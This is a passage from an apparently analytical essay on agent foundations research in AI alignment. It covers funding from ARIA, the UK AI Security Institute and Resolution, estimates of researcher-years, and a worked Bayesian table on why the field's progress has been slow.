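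Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that this method can recover an approximate causal model of the relevant part of the world from any agent that chooses well enough under many such changes. Levine asks how many experiments this takes if the observer sees only individual choices, not the exact probability of each one. This question is clear partly because it assumes that we already know the agent's goal and that the agent's decision doesn't affect the other relevant variables. Levine's survey contains two different mathematical accounts of what an agent is, and Levine doesn't choose between them.

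In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (July 2025) asked for problems for another collection, to be presented at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. The collection already included questions from ARC and from researchers who use causal models. The subjects Kumar planned to add, such as the theory of how neural networks learn, were also mostly outside agent foundations in the narrow sense.

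Public funders have tended to support mathematics that is closer to a statement engineers can use. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, ARIA, the British agency that funds Dovetail, calls mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying AI. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* sets out a plan to fund both long-term theory and applications, aiming to give numerical guarantees for systems such as AI that controls physical machinery. Engineers can often say what safety means for such a machine, for instance that a boiler's pressure must stay below a certain limit, but nobody can yet write a similar condition for an agent that rewrites itself.

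The UK AI Security Institute has run the £30 million Alignment Project. Its grants are typically between £50,000 and £1 million, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, which announced extra money for the programme. At those sizes, £30 million would fund between 30 and 600 projects. The projects cover many fields, including information theory and cryptography, so the total is weak evidence of how much labour went into agent foundations.

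### New researchers, or the same ones

The largest new source of money is Resolution, a non-profit launched in June 2026 by researchers from the UK institute and from Timaeus, which studies how neural networks learn. It aims to automate much of the work on alignment theory with AI, and to have 40 to 80 FTEs within two years. Its founders don't expect theorem proving to be enough. They wrote that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions", and that AI doesn't yet match the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving.

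Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes $108 million in basic funding and up to $52 million more, depending on hiring and computing needs. The whole grant is more than 40 times what Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI in 2017. But most of the money will go to computing and to alignment research other than agent foundations.

According to Jeremy Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, the team has five members so far: Gillen, Kaarel Hänni and three former members of MIRI's team (Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant). They are studying concepts, trust between agents and the foundations of game theory. The team plans to hire more experienced researchers soon and junior ones later, but for now it has mostly brought together people who already worked on these problems. Gillen isn't sure how much AI will help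 them.

If the five work full-time for five years, they will add 25 researcher-years to the middle count of 135. Under the log-uniform prior up to a million researcher-years, they would have about a 2% chance of solving a given main problem. An AI that instantly did the 20% of the work that isn't about definitions would raise that chance to 2.3%. An AI that made them ten times as productive at everything would raise it to 12%. Even then, they would probably fail, and we would learn little from the failure.

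Newly recruited mathematicians have not yet provided better evidence. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, has a theory track that looks for people with "deep mathematical maturity" to work on agent foundations and related subjects, but they need time to learn the field. It isn't clear whether Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who went to OpenAI, will work on agent foundations there. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes recruiting mathematicians to alignment as a stretch goal, less urgent than warning those about to join AI companies.

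### What each result would mean

The field's slow progress could be due to too little effort, too little ability, or problems that nobody has posed well. These explanations overlap, because posing a problem well takes effort and ability. But they lead to different predictions about what several years of work with strong AI systems would achieve on both the stated problems and the vague ones.

The table uses invented numbers to show how such an attempt could change our minds. Each of the three explanations starts with a probability of one in three. Each cell gives the chance of a result if the explanation is right, followed by the explanation's probability after we see that result.

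| Result of a serious attempt with AI | Too little effort | Too little human ability | Problems not well posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main problems solved | 60%, then 55% | 40%, then 36% | 10%, then 9% |
| Only stated problems solved | 30%, then 20% | 40%, then 27% | 80%, then 53% |
| Few problems of either kind solved | 10%, then 25% | 20%, then 50% | 10%, then 25% |

Even a complete success by an AI system would tell us little about whether the field had lacked labour or ability. The system would add a huge amount of labour, which raises N, the number of researcher-years. But it may also be more able than any human mathematician, which would raise q, the amount done in each researcher-year. We could learn more from how the solution works. If it used only familiar ideas, as the argument about DupocBot and CupodBot does, a larger human field could probably have found it. A solution that the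 best mathematicians struggled to follow would suggest that human researchers had lacked the ability to find it.

The results so far look most like the middle row, since AI has settled some stated problems and done badly at developing new theory. But that row applies only if people have seriously tried to use AI to solve the main problems, and they haven't. Without such attempts, we learn almost nothing about effort or ability.

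The lack of attempts may be slight evidence that the problems aren't well posed, because people naturally give a theorem prover the problems they can state. Suppose the chance of seeing so few attempts is 90% if the problems aren't well posed and 60% under each of the other explanations. The probability that they aren't well posed then rises from 33% to 43%. Even that increase may be too large, since a field this small would make few attempts even at well-posed problems.

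A larger group of people no more able than MIRI's researchers would be a cleaner test than AI, because it would raise N without raising q. They would need to spend much of their time looking for definitions, using AI to quickly check what follows from each one. If they found a good account of counterlogicals, it would be hard to argue that the problem had been beyond human ability.
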